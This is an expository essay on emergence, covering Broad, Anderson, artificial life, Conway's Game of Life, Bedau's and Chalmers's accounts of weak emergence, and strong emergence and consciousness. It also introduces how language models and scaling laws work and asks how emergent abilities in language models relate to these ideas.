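# Emergence in artificial life and in the debate about sudden ability gains in large language models

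## Background: emergence, artificial life and language models

Emergence occurs when a whole has properties that its parts lack. Water is wet, but a single water molecule is not. Diamond and graphite both consist only of carbon atoms, yet diamond is hard and transparent while graphite is soft and black, because the atoms interact differently. The physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) gives these examples in *Emergence* and treats such novelty as the defining characteristic of emergence. Other writers add unpredictability, irreducibility, self-organisation or sudden change. McKenzie points out that nobody has established whether any of these is necessary or sufficient for novelty.

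In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) described the puzzle of emergence through two hallmarks. Emergent phenomena consist of and arise from underlying processes, but they are also somehow autonomous from those processes. A tornado, for example, consists of air and water molecules, yet it holds together and moves as a unit, and a person can understand tornadoes quite well without knowing any particle physics. Bedau wrote that the two hallmarks at worst contradict each other and at best suggest getting something from nothing. He later restated them as dependence and autonomy. A definition of emergence needs dependence because otherwise the tornado would be something extra, added to the air. It also needs autonomy, or every property of a whole, including the weight of a sack of potatoes, would count as emergent.

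### Origins of the idea

In 1843, John Stuart Mill distinguished two ways in which causes act together, though he did not use the word "emergence". When causes combine mechanically, as when several forces push one body, their joint effect is the sum of the effects each would have alone. When they combine in the way chemicals do, the joint effect differs from that sum. The encyclopedia entry *Emergence* gives the example of zinc and hydrogen chloride, which react to form zinc chloride, a substance with properties that neither ingredient has. George Henry Lewes introduced the term in 1875, calling an effect "resultant" if a person can calculate it by adding and subtracting the separate causes, such as an object's weight, and "emergent" if not.

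In the 1920s Samuel Alexander, C. Lloyd Morgan and C. D. Broad built a philosophy of nature on this distinction. Historians group them with Mill and Lewes as the British emergentists. They wanted a middle position between mechanists, who held that physics and chemistry could explain an organism completely, and vitalists, who believed in an additional, non-material ingredient, often called "entelechy". The emergentists accepted that organisms contain only matter, but held that matter in certain arrangements acquires new properties with laws of their own.

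Broad (1925) gives the most exact version in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*. A property of a whole made of parts A, B and C in an arrangement R is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes with a different arrangement. The last condition makes the test demanding, because it allows the investigator to study the parts in every other combination first. A clock's behaviour is not emergent, because someone who has never seen a clock but knows how springs and wheels behave elsewhere can work out what it will do. As far as anyone knew in 1925, the properties of silver chloride were emergent, because a chemist who had studied silver, chlorine and all their other compounds would still have had to examine silver chloride itself.

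Broad accepted that the parts determine the whole. Whenever silver and chlorine combine in the right way, the result has the properties of silver chloride. His answer to the puzzle is therefore that the parts fix the whole's properties (dependence), but no one can deduce those properties from the parts (autonomy).

The words "as far as anyone knew" are a difficulty because a failure to deduce something may reflect the limits of current science rather than a fact about the world. Broad admitted that he could give no conclusive example, and quantum mechanics soon explained chemical bonding, although chemistry had looked like the best case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, emergentism lost its popularity shortly after Broad wrote, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry weakened the boundaries between levels. Interest returned from the 1970s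 with the study of complex non-linear systems.

### "More Is Different"

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) argued that new properties appear at higher levels, without assuming gaps in the basic laws. He "fully" accepted reductionism, the view that the same simple laws govern all ordinary matter, but rejected the inference that a scientist who has these laws can reconstruct the world from them. He arranged the sciences in a rough order, from particle physics through many-body physics, chemistry and biology to psychology and the social sciences. The things that one science studies obey the laws of the science below it, but he argued that each level requires new concepts and generalisations, and that finding them takes as much creativity as the level below did.

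His evidence came from broken symmetry. A system has a symmetry if it looks the same from different viewpoints, for example directly and in a mirror. In quantum mechanics, a state that does not change in time must have the same symmetry as the laws that govern it. The ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen atom leaks through the triangle of hydrogens and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Each pyramid is lopsided, but this does not violate the rule because neither one stays constant. The state that does is an equal mixture of both pyramids, which is symmetrical.

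Anderson then moved to heavier molecules. Hydrogen phosphide has twice the mass of ammonia and inverts at a tenth of the frequency. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it inverting at a measurable rate, although in theory it should. Sugar molecules have about 40 atoms; those made by living organisms all spiral in the same direction and never invert. A crystal with an electrical polarity would take longer than the age of the universe to reverse spontaneously. The matter no longer shows the symmetry of the laws that govern it. As the rate of inversion drops from case to case, the useful description changes somewhere along the way from a molecule that flips to an object with a fixed shape. In the mathematical limit of infinitely many particles, this change becomes sharp, and physicists call it a phase transition.

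Anderson noted that physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it. The delay shows that the derivation was hard, but physicists did find it. Anderson expected building up from the laws to be "all but impossible", which is a weaker claim than Broad's non-deducibility "even in theory". Anderson (1991) later described the article as an early manifesto for a way of doing physics that develops complexity out of simplicity.

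### Artificial life

Researchers in artificial life try to produce that development themselves. The field took shape at a workshop that the computer scientist Christopher Langton organised at Los Alamos National Laboratory in September 1987. Langton thought biologists could not easily tell which features of life are essential and which are accidents of history on Earth, because all known life descends from common ancestors and uses the same carbon chemistry. Since organisms with another chemistry are unlikely to turn up, he proposed in *A New Definition of Artificial Life* that researchers build some. Biologists had mostly started with the organism and worked down to its molecules, but Langton wanted to start with many simple objects that follow rules and work up to the behaviour of the whole. He named emergent behaviour as the key concept of the field.

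About 160 people attended. In his report of spring 1988, Langton wrote that the most lifelike demonstrations all came from bottom-up systems, in which simple entities reacted to their surroundings and no rule described the behaviour of the whole. Systems with global rules looked rigid by comparison. The standard was informal ("I'll recognize life when I see it"), and the audience applauded the models that met it. The applause is evidence that the models looked alive to experts, but it doesn't show much more.

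Gershenson, Trianni and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Organization and Artificial Life*, divide the field into three branches:

- **Soft** artificial life consists of computer simulations. The best-known example is the "boids" model of Craig Reynolds, from 1987. Each simulated bird stays close to its neighbours, matches their direction and avoids colliding with them. These rules produce a flock. In one trial the flock parted to pass a pillar, while one boid hit the pillar, fluttered and struggled along behind, which nobody had planned.
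- **Hard** artificial life uses physical robots. Researchers have run experiments with swarms of more than a thousand of them, and have studied how groups of robots assemble into structures, choose a common direction or reach a decision without a leader.
- **Wet** artificial life works with chemistry. In research on the origins of life, molecules assemble by themselves into protocells, simple compartments that resemble a cell.

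### The Game of Life

The standard example of emergence in this field is a simulation that predates the workshop. The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of square cells. Each cell is either alive or dead, and each has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. Time advances in steps, and at every step all cells change together according to one rule, which Bedau gives as follows:

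- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours were alive at the previous step.
- A living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of its neighbours were alive. Otherwise it survives.

Some patterns never change, such as a square block of four living cells, where each cell survives because it has exactly three living neighbours. Others oscillate, and the glider, a pattern of five living cells, travels across the grid. In the diagrams below, "#" marks a living cell and "." a dead one, and every diagram shows the same part of the grid.

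```
Step 0     Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At step 0, the topmost living cell and the cell at the left end of the row of three each have only one living neighbour, so both die. Two dead cells have exactly three living neighbours, one directly above that left end and one directly below the middle of the row. Both come alive, which gives step 1. In the next step, one cell dies of isolation, another dies of overcrowding because it has four living neighbours, and two new cells come alive. The pattern at step 2 is the original one reflected across the diagonal. Two more steps, each with two deaths and two births, restore the original shape one cell further down and one cell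 further to the right. The glider has four phases and repeats them forever if nothing is in its path.

Cells only switch on and off. None of them moves, and the rule contains nothing about gliders, motion or direction. Yet an observer can predict where the glider will be after 400 steps (100 cells down and 100 to the right) without applying the rule. Both hallmarks are therefore present in a system simple enough to check by hand. Other patterns, called glider guns, emit gliders at regular intervals, and "eaters" destroy them on contact. Conway used gliders, guns and eaters to build logic gates, and he proved that a suitable arrangement of these gates can carry out any computation.

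A glider would fail Broad's test for the same reason the clock does, since anyone who knows the rule can work out what the pattern will do. If it is emergent, it is emergent in a weaker sense. Philosophers therefore distinguish weak emergence, which is compatible with being fully derivable from the parts, from strong emergence, which is not.

### Language models

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the software selects a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns a sequence into probabilities. Large models have many billions of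 them.

Training sets the parameters. It begins with random values and a large collection of text. The training program compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that actually follows, then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual token more probable, and repeats this over enormous quantities of text. The loss measures how well the model predicts. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, … x_T it is

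L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

that is, the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A token with a probability of one half contributes 0.69 to the sum, and a token with a probability of one in a hundred contributes 4.6. A lower loss means better prediction. Developers of chat systems add further stages of training, but this first one already produces models that can translate or do sums, although nobody writes rules for translation or arithmetic into them.

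Model scale is the size of this training, in parameters, in tokens of text or in total computation. As it grows, the loss falls along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a curve, often a power law such as

L(N) = L_∞ + a · N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters, L_∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and a and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If α were 0.1, for instance, a model with ten times as many parameters would have about 21% less of the removable loss. Such formulas let developers estimate the loss of a large model before they pay for its training.

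Users care less about a model's loss than about what it can do, which researchers measure with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. A benchmark might contain a thousand additions of three-digit numbers, with the score being the share that the model gets right. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts a few solved problems before the one to be solved. These examples show the model what kind of continuation fits, without changing its parameters.

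A benchmark score need not follow the loss. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and three-digit sums are a tiny part of that text, so the loss can fall smoothly while the score for addition stays near zero over a long range of model scale and then climbs. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if they are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They compared models with each other, whereas Broad compared a whole with its parts and Langton compared a system's behaviour with the rules its builders had written. What does "emergent" mean in each of these uses, and does any of those meanings apply to the sudden gains in ability that language models appear to make?

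## Weak emergence: derivable only by simulation, or merely unexpected

A person can derive a glider from its parts, so calling it emergent requires a definition that allows for such derivation. Two definitions of this kind share the name "weak emergence". Bedau defines the term by how the whole can be derived from its parts. The philosopher David Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, defines it by what someone who knows the parts would expect. Chalmers refers readers to Bedau for a discussion of the same notion, but the two definitions classify some simple cases differently, including the glider.

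### Bedau's definition

Bedau considers a system S made of small parts. Its microstate is the state of all those parts at a given moment, which in the Game of Life is a complete list of which cells are alive. A macrostate is a state of the whole system that consists only of the states of its parts, such as having more than a hundred living cells. Interesting macrostates typically leave out detail. For example, many different microstates have more than a hundred living cells.

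The microdynamic D is the rule that turns one microstate into the next. It is usually local, meaning that each part responds only to nearby parts, as each cell in the Game of Life responds to its eight neighbours. The external conditions are all the facts outside the system that affect its parts. A closed system with a deterministic rule has just one, its initial state. For an open system, Bedau also counts everything that enters or leaves, and if the rule involves chance, he counts the outcome of each chance event. He can therefore speak of deriving a random system's behaviour, because the chance outcomes are among the conditions given.

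A macrostate P of a system S with dynamics D is weakly emergent if and only if it "can be derived from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation". Simulating S means applying D to its initial state and then to each resulting state, adding the external conditions as they occur. After each step one can check whether P holds, because P consists only of states of the parts. Simulation is therefore always one way to derive P, but P is not weakly emergent if it also has a shorter derivation.

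If a savings account pays 3% interest a year, one can find the balance after 50 years by adding the interest 50 times, which amounts to a simulation, or by multiplying the deposit by 1.03⁵⁰. Because this short cut exists, the balance is not weakly emergent. Bedau credits James Crutchfield and colleagues, who wrote about chaos in 1986, with the essential point that the work grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead one wants to look when there is no short cut, but hardly grows at all when there is a formula.

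Bedau insists that weak emergence depends on whether a short derivation exists, regardless of whether anyone has found one or suspects that one exists. He imagines a "Laplacian supercalculator" who calculates without error and far faster than any person. She would finish the simulation sooner, but she would still have to go through every step. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2002), Bedau adds the case of a new Newton who discovers a short cut for some class of systems. The discovery changes people's beliefs about which properties are weakly emergent without changing which ones are.

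### The R pentomino

Bedau's best-known example is the R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells in the Game of Life. These are its first three steps:

```
Step 0     Step 1     Step 2     Step 3
. . . .    . . . .    . . # .    . # # .
. . # #    . # # #    . # # .    . # # #
. # # .    . # . .    # . . #    # . . #
. . # .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # .
```

In the first step, the middle cell dies because it has four living neighbours, and the dead cells directly above and below the leftmost living cell come alive. Over the first four steps, the number of living cells goes from 5 to 6, 7, 9 and 8. A glider returns to its original shape after four steps, but the R pentomino has not repeated itself by then, so there is no cycle to extrapolate from. After 100 steps it has left behind five blocks, a glider, a blinker (a row of three cells that alternates between horizontal and vertical)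 and some unstable clusters. After 150 steps there are two gliders but only three blocks.

The R pentomino stops growing after 1,103 steps, leaving still patterns and blinkers that just fit into a region of 51 by 109 cells. Any gliders that have escaped travel on, but a glider always has five cells, so they add nothing more to the total. Other patterns do grow forever. A glider gun adds five living cells with each glider it emits, and the R pentomino would also grow forever if it kept emitting gliders that nothing destroyed. The end of its growth follows strictly from five cells and one rule, but Bedau knows of no way to derive it except to let the pattern run through all 1,103 steps.

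Many patterns in the same game, including the block and the blinker, have short derivations. One can also see without running a simulation that a field of widely spaced blocks and blinkers will never produce a glider.

A small change to the rule can remove weak emergence from a system. In a variant that Bedau calls Spreading Life, a dead cell comes alive if at least one neighbour is alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell grows into a square of (2t + 1)² living cells after t steps, so one multiplication gives the count after 1,103 steps, which is 4,870,849. The R pentomino obviously grows forever under this rule. The cells of Spreading Life are as simple as those of the Game of Life, and its rule is just as local. The only difference relevant to Bedau's definition is that the effects of its rule can be calculated without simulating each step.

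Bedau calls systems without such a short cut "computationally irreducible", a term he takes from Stephen Wolfram. No computation essentially simpler than the system's own step-by-step process can determine what the system will do. Bedau equates computational irreducibility with weak emergence, and he applies both to nature as well as to computer models. In a natural system, causes also act locally and their effects accumulate from moment to moment, so in a trivial sense the system simulates itself. On this view, if weather has no short cut, it would be weakly emergent even if nobody had ever modelled it.

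No algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, whether the pattern will ever settle down, so this question has no general short cut. The proof combines Conway's demonstration that patterns in the game can carry out any computation with Alan Turing's earlier proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program will ever stop. The result doesn't exclude a short cut for a particular pattern, and anyone can confirm that the R pentomino settles down by running it on a computer.

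Researchers can find laws even without short cuts. Bedau considers whether a pattern produces, within 100 steps, a glider that survives for at least 12 steps. He shows two random patterns, one of which is producing a glider by step 26, while the other has produced none by step 115. In general, one cannot tell in advance which patterns will produce such a glider. But someone who runs many random patterns will find that most do, and can measure the proportion k and state the law that a random pattern does so with probability k. The evidence for this law comes from watching the Game of Life run, as a biologist might watch animals. Bedau sees this as the autonomy that a definition of emergence requires. The game's rule generates every glider, but researchers discover the regularities by studying the gliders themselves.

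### Mutation rates that evolve

Bedau's second example is closer to the work of artificial life researchers. Norman Packard devised a model in which agents move about a two-dimensional world and consume resources, which the program replenishes at a constant rate. Each agent's genes encode its strategy for moving in response to what it senses nearby. Agents that find enough resources survive and reproduce, and their genes can mutate during reproduction. The program controls only such local events, and no part of it sets how well the population as a whole adapts.

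Earlier experiments with fixed mutation rates had shown a transition at rates between roughly 0.001 and 0.01. The population kept whatever strategy it had when the rate was far below this range, while at rates well above it the gene pool was a mixture of unrelated strategies that changed constantly. Populations gathered resources best at rates just below the transition. Bedau and his colleagues suspected that evolution has to balance "memory", the preservation of strategies that work, against "innovation", the supply of new ones, and that this balance is found near the transition.

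To test this, Bedau and Seymour gave each agent a gene that set its own mutation rate. This gene also mutated, at a separate rate shared by the whole population. If the hypothesis was right, natural selection should drive the mutation rates into the critical band. In a control without selection, the rates drifted randomly. When selection acted on the genes, the rates dropped sharply. In a typical run they were high for the first 20,000 steps, fell during the next 20,000 and then stayed clustered in the band. The amount of uneaten resources fell at the same time, which means that the population had become more efficient.

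In a further experiment, the researchers changed the need for innovation by scrambling the strategy genes of every living agent at step 333,333. The population lost everything it had learned, which made memory useless. Uneaten resources rose steeply, and the average mutation rate rose immediately afterwards. By the time the mutation rate peaked, the population had recovered much of its efficiency. Uneaten resources and the mutation rate then returned to their earlier levels.

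The control and the scrambling are good evidence that selection moves the mutation rate towards a useful value. There is less evidence that this behaviour is weakly emergent. Bedau argues that the agents interact in so many non-additive ways that nobody could derive the result without a simulation, but he reports no attempt to derive it by other means. The result was also unsurprising, since the researchers had predicted it. This is consistent with Bedau's definition, because they based the prediction on earlier simulations and did not derive it from the rules that govern the agents. But it could matter a great deal under a definition of emergence that refers to expectations.

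### Weak emergence as the unexpected

Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent with respect to a lower-level domain if truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern that domain. His clearest example is the glider, a moving pattern in the Game of Life. Someone who knows only the game's rule may well not expect such patterns, although they follow from the rule and the initial state. Chalmers says the pattern is not obvious from the start because deducing it takes some calculation.

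In *Thoughts on emergence*, a post to an internet discussion group, Chalmers (1990) looked for a definition between two useless extremes. Defining emergent properties as those that nobody could ever deduce leaves hardly any, except possibly consciousness, while defining them as those that the parts lack means that even filing cabinets and packs of cards have plenty. Chalmers observed that people usually call a property emergent when it is easier to understand in its own right than through the level below. He concluded that "emergence is a psychological property", which depends on how interesting and how hard to deduce an observer finds the property. An XOR gate, a circuit that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, does something that none of its components does, but this follows so obviously from the components that it does not seem emergent.

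The glider shows how much the two definitions differ. It is surprising, and it is Chalmers's model case of weak emergence, but on Bedau's definition the path of a lone glider is not weakly emergent because it has a short derivation. The rule is the same everywhere on the grid, so the glider's four-step cycle must repeat forever, and finding its position after a million steps takes no more work than after 400. Bedau gives a lone glider as an example of a pattern whose behaviour one can work out without a simulation.

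A result can also be weakly emergent without being unexpected. In the variant that Bedau calls 3-3 Life, a living cell survives only if it has exactly three living neighbours. Bedau reports, from experiments, a general law that random patterns in this variant soon collapse into a few still patterns and blinkers. Someone who has seen several runs will not be surprised by what remains after the next one. But nobody can say exactly which blocks and blinkers will remain, or where, without running the pattern, so the exact result is weakly emergent on Bedau's definition. He also counts the fact that the pattern stops growing as weakly emergent, because the observer knows it by generalising from experience rather than by deriving it from the rule.

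Whether Chalmers must disagree about 3-3 Life depends on what "unexpected" means. The scattered blocks and blinkers do not count as unexpected if the word means contrary to what an observer expected. They do count if it means only that the observer did not foresee them, but then so does the result of every coin toss. Chalmers called his definition a first approximation and noted that some of its consequences depend on how one understands this word.

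### A test based on surprise

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), a companion to their article *Design, Observation, Surprise!*, made surprise the centre of a practical test. They worried that researchers used "emergence" to attract attention and to excuse themselves from explaining their results. If a bank's accounting program behaves unexpectedly, they remarked, the programmer starts looking for the bug, but an artificial life researcher may solemnly record emergent behaviour and move on. They took Turing as their model, who had replaced the question of what intelligence is with a test that a human judge can carry out. Their own test has three conditions:

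- **Design.** A designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language L₁.
- **Observation.** An observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the running system in a language L₂.
- **Surprise.** L₁ and L₂ are different languages, and the causal link between the interactions and the behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

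Because the observer must know the design, mere ignorance of how a system works is not enough. A spectator who is amazed by a magic trick would not count. Ronald and colleagues applied the conditions to four systems, with themselves as observers:

| System | Design (L₁) | Observation (L₂) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wasps | Each wasp places bricks according to the bricks it can see nearby | Large nests that closely resemble real ones | Emergent |
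| Langton's ant | The ant moves one cell at a time. It paints a white cell black and turns right, and paints a black cell white and turns left | After tens of thousands of moves, a "highway" of fixed width that extends indefinitely | Emergent |
| Simulated birds | Each bird keeps its distance, matches its neighbours' direction and stays close to them | A flock that parts at an obstacle and reunites | Emergent in 1987, but arguably no longer |
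| Mobile robot | The robot avoids obstacles and seeks walls | The robot follows a wall | Not emergent |

Luc Steels, who described the robot, had called its behaviour emergent because the robot has no sensor for its distance from the wall and describing what it does requires a new category, "following a wall". Ronald and colleagues agreed that two languages were involved, but they found no surprise, because anyone who knows that a robot avoids obstacles and seeks walls can readily work out that it will travel alongside them.

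The conclusion about the birds is harder to accept. The 1987 program produces the same flocks today, and only the audience has changed, because computer graphics made the technique familiar. Ronald and colleagues accepted that the diagnosis depends on how sophisticated the observer is. Critics regard this dependence as a reason to leave surprise out of the definition. Damper, in *Emergence and Levels of Abstraction*, objects that surprise is "in the eye of the beholder" and tends to disappear with study.

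Damper's example is Zipf's law. In many languages, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one. George Zipf found this so remarkable that he thought it reflected a principle of least effort peculiar to intelligent behaviour. In 1961 Benoit Mandelbrot showed that a "language" produced by hitting typewriter keys at random also obeys the law, and in 1992 Wentian Li gave a very simple proof of this.

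The reason takes only a few lines. Suppose that a typewriter has 26 letters and a space bar, and that every key is equally likely. There are 26 times as many possible words of six letters as of five, but each particular word of six letters is 27 times as rare. Each additional letter therefore multiplies the typical rank by 26 and divides the frequency by 27, which gives

f ∝ r^(−ln 27 / ln 26) ≈ r^(−1.01)

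where f is the frequency of a word and r its rank. This is very nearly the inverse proportion that Zipf found, apart from small steps where the length of the words changes. The derivation explains the law for random text only, so it doesn't show why human languages follow it. But it does show that a pattern can astonish a careful scholar for years and still have a derivation that fits in a paragraph. The law for random text passes the test of surprise for someone who has not seen the argument, and it fails Bedau's definition for everyone.

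John Holland, a pioneer of the study of complex systems, gave Damper another objection to the surprise test. John von Neumann designed a machine that reproduces itself, and Holland considers it a great example of emergence "even though we now know it in detail". His objection relies on the reader agreeing that the machine is still emergent. A supporter of the test can deny this, but would then have to accept that a complete explanation of how a system works is enough to end its emergence.

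Ronald and colleagues suggested two ways to reduce the problem. The first, repeated in Ronald and Sipper (2001), is to consider how quickly the surprise wears off. People are easy to surprise, so what counts is how much effort an observer needs to connect the local rules with the behaviour of the whole. This brings the test closer to Bedau's, since a connection without a short cut will remain laborious even for an expert. The second way is for researchers to write down what they expect before they run the system. A result is then judged against a dated record, which later familiarity cannot change, so the flocks of 1987 would still count as surprising relative to what observers expected in 1987. But this test also depends on the quality of the forecast, and a careless forecaster would find emergence too easily.

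### Objections to Bedau's definition

Bedau's definition has the opposite difficulty. Whether something is weakly emergent doesn't depend on the observer, but nobody can be sure that it is. Establishing that the growth of the R pentomino is weakly emergent would require proving that no short derivation of its final state exists. Bedau knows of no such proof, and one may not exist. He replies that an unproved claim can still have strong empirical support, as most claims in science do. In this case the support is that many people have studied the Game of Life and have found no way to learn the R pentomino's final state except by running it.

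That is respectable evidence, but Broad had the same kind of evidence for his claim about silver chloride, and that claim did not survive quantum mechanics. Failed attempts to find a short cut show only that the people who tried did not find one. In practice, then, researchers who apply Bedau's definition rely on evidence rather like Chalmers's criterion, that people find something hard to deduce. The definitions still treat later discoveries differently. If someone found a short derivation for the R pentomino tomorrow, Bedau would have to say that the end of its growth had never been weakly emergent, whereas on Chalmers's view it could have been emergent until then.

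Bedau's 2002 paper complicates this contrast by allowing degrees of weak emergence. Its central concept still covers properties that can be derived only by a finite and feasible simulation. A stronger kind would require a simulation that is infinite or too large to carry out. A weaker kind would cover properties that have a shortcut in principle but that people must simulate in practice. This last kind depends on human abilities, since a derivation that is impractical today may be routine in ten years, so Bedau can defend the objectivity of his central concept but not of everything on the scale.

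Bedau returned to the issue in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008). Among other arguments, he examines the claim that people call something emergent only because they don't know a simpler explanation. He describes weak emergence there as "explanatory incompressibility". The whole can be explained in terms of its parts, but the explanation can't be shortened. One has to "crawl the causal web", following the interactions among the parts from each moment to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same label for Bedau's view as a whole. The 2008 wording shifts attention from prediction to explanation, but the requirement is recognisably the same as in 1997.

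Another complaint is that weak emergence is too common to be worth a name. Timothy O'Connor, who defends a stronger concept, says that theorists of emergence do not usually have in mind something like a knife's ability to slice a loaf of bread. Bedau concedes that this ability may well be weakly emergent with respect to the knife's molecules, and that the Game of Life contains endless arbitrary macrostates that nobody can derive without a simulation. He does not regard this as a flaw. He holds that weak emergence is "the rule rather than the exception", that most instances of it are boring, and that researchers have to pick out the important ones. If he is right, saying that a system has emergent properties tells us very little about it.

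In 2002 Bedau compared two streams of six evenly spaced gliders. The first comes from an irregular mess of cells that happens to emit them, and the only explanation is the history of each cell involved. The second comes from a glider gun. The histories of the cells explain this stream too, but they don't show that the gun would have produced six more gliders if other patterns had destroyed the first six, or that a different arrangement of cells forming the same kind of gun would have produced the same stream. The explanation "there is a glider gun" remains true across all these changes, so it contains information that no single history of the cells provides. Bedau calls this robust weak emergence and believes that it reveals an objective structure in the world. Traffic jams also have it. When a transit strike pushes traffic density above a critical level, everyone is late for work, whichever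 cars are on the road.

The distinction deals well with accidents but is less helpful with the knife, because countless arrangements of molecules would make an equally good blade. If the knife's ability to slice is weakly emergent at all, it is robustly so. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, tightens the definition in another way. She argues that it is not enough for simulation to be the only derivation, and that the system's macrostates must also be algorithmically compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full list can capture them. The output of a glider gun meets this condition, since "one glider every 46 steps" describes a stream of any length. Her definition therefore requires behavior that takes a long derivation from the parts but can be described briefly.

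The most basic objection is that nothing derivable should be called emergent. For Broad, a property was emergent only if it could not be deduced from the parts even in theory, and a simulation is a deduction. Bedau admits that he departs from the letter of this tradition, since anyone with complete knowledge of the parts could in principle predict a weakly emergent state, but he thinks he preserves its spirit. Predicting the state of an open system would require knowing every accidental outside influence in advance, which nobody does. Even in a closed system like the Game of Life, one can "predict" the fate of the R pentomino only by watching it happen step by step, and the philosopher M. A. Stone has argued that this is not prediction at all.

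Bedau also appeals to how scientists use the word. In a few minutes of looking through books near his desk, he found several research titles about emergent colonies, markets and metabolisms, all using "emergent" in his sense. This shows that the usage exists, but not that it is a good one. His better argument is that weakly emergent states have both hallmarks of emergence: they depend on the parts, which generate them completely, and they are autonomous because researchers can discover and state their regularities only at the level of the whole. This combination is neither contradictory nor mysterious. He suggests that critics who find it disappointing may have grown used to thinking that emergence must be mysterious. He accepts that his concept will not satisfy people who want emergence to account for phenomena that no knowledge of the parts could explain, and he says consciousness might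 be such a phenomenon.

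## Strong emergence and downward causation

Philosophers call emergence strong when it goes beyond anything derivable from the parts, but they use the term for two different claims. Chalmers defines strong emergence through deduction. A phenomenon is strongly emergent with respect to a lower-level domain if nobody could deduce the truths about it from the truths in that domain, even in principle. Timothy O'Connor's definition of 1994, which Bedau reports, concerns causes instead. A property P of an object is emergent if it meets four conditions:

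- P supervenes on the properties of the object's parts, which means that P cannot differ unless something about the parts differs.
- None of the parts has P.
- P is distinct from every structural property of the object, that is, from any property that consists only in the parts having certain properties and relations.
- P has a direct "downward" influence on how the parts behave.

The last condition is the controversial one. O'Connor means that the whole influences its parts in a way that does not work through the parts themselves. A tornado carries its own air molecules around in circles, but this influence would not count because it works only through collisions between molecules.

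Yates (2013), in *Emergence*, describes two steps in deducing a property. One first defines the property by its causes and effects, and then finds a physical property that has those causes and effects. For example, water boils at 100°C and hydrogen sulphide, a chemically similar compound, at about −60°C, because water is much more cohesive. Being cohesive means having parts that attract each other, and the law of electrical forces implies that water molecules attract each other because their charge is unevenly distributed. Both steps succeed, so the cohesiveness of water is not strongly emergent.

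Suppose instead that charge were spread evenly across each water molecule and physics predicted that water is a gas at room temperature, but water was liquid anyway. Its cohesiveness would then affect the molecules in a way that no physical property explained, as O'Connor's definition requires. Yet this imaginary water might not meet Chalmers's definition, because someone with a complete record of the molecules' movements could deduce that the water is liquid, even though nobody could have predicted those movements from the laws of physics and the initial state. Chalmers treats such cases as an intermediate but still radical kind of emergence.

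Deducing pain seems to fail at the first step, which is defining it. One can define pain as the state that results from tissue damage and makes people say "ouch", but this leaves out the fact that it hurts. If nobody can deduce that fact, pain is strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense, whether or not the hurting affects the body. Each definition of strong emergence can therefore apply without the other.

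The philosopher Jaegwon Kim (2009), in *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible*, advised against including downward causation in the definition of emergence, because it is so controversial that it would make real cases harder to defend. But he also asked what point emergent properties could have if they brought no new causal powers.

### Consciousness as the one clear case

Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. A system is conscious, in his sense, if there is something it is like to be that system. He mentions two arguments. A colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains could not deduce what it is like to see red. It also seems coherent to imagine a world physically identical to this one in which nobody is conscious. If the physical facts logically implied the facts about consciousness, such a world would involve a contradiction.

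Chalmers still finds it plausible that duplicating a person's brain state would duplicate their conscious state, though by natural law rather than logical necessity. The laws connecting brain states with experiences would be basic laws in addition to those of physics. This suggests an answer to Kim, who suspects that it may be incoherent to say that a property is determined by its base but can't be deduced from it. On Chalmers's view, the physical facts determine the experience only together with these additional laws, so the experience can't be deduced from physical truths alone.

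Chalmers sees no such gap in chemistry, biology or economics. Nobody has derived every law of chemistry from physics, but he replies that someone who knew the position of every atom at every moment could plausibly work out which molecules exist, even if they couldn't derive the laws.

Wilson (2024) rejects both arguments about consciousness in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, a summary of her book. She responds to the first by arguing that the scientist may not have complete physical knowledge, because some physical facts may be knowable only by having the experience. Against the second, she argues that inference to the best explanation is a better guide to what is possible than what people can conceive, and that it does not clearly support the possibility of a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness.

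Wilson also objects to defining strong emergence by a failure of deduction, since similar failures occur in artificial systems that clearly have no new fundamental powers. This is a good objection to definitions based on practical unpredictability, but a weaker one to Chalmers's, which requires that deduction fail even in principle. Chalmers says that the patterns in the Game of Life are deducible. On consciousness, Yates points out that the laws of physics are the same whether experiences are something additional or only seem to be, so it is hard to see how scientific progress could settle the dispute.

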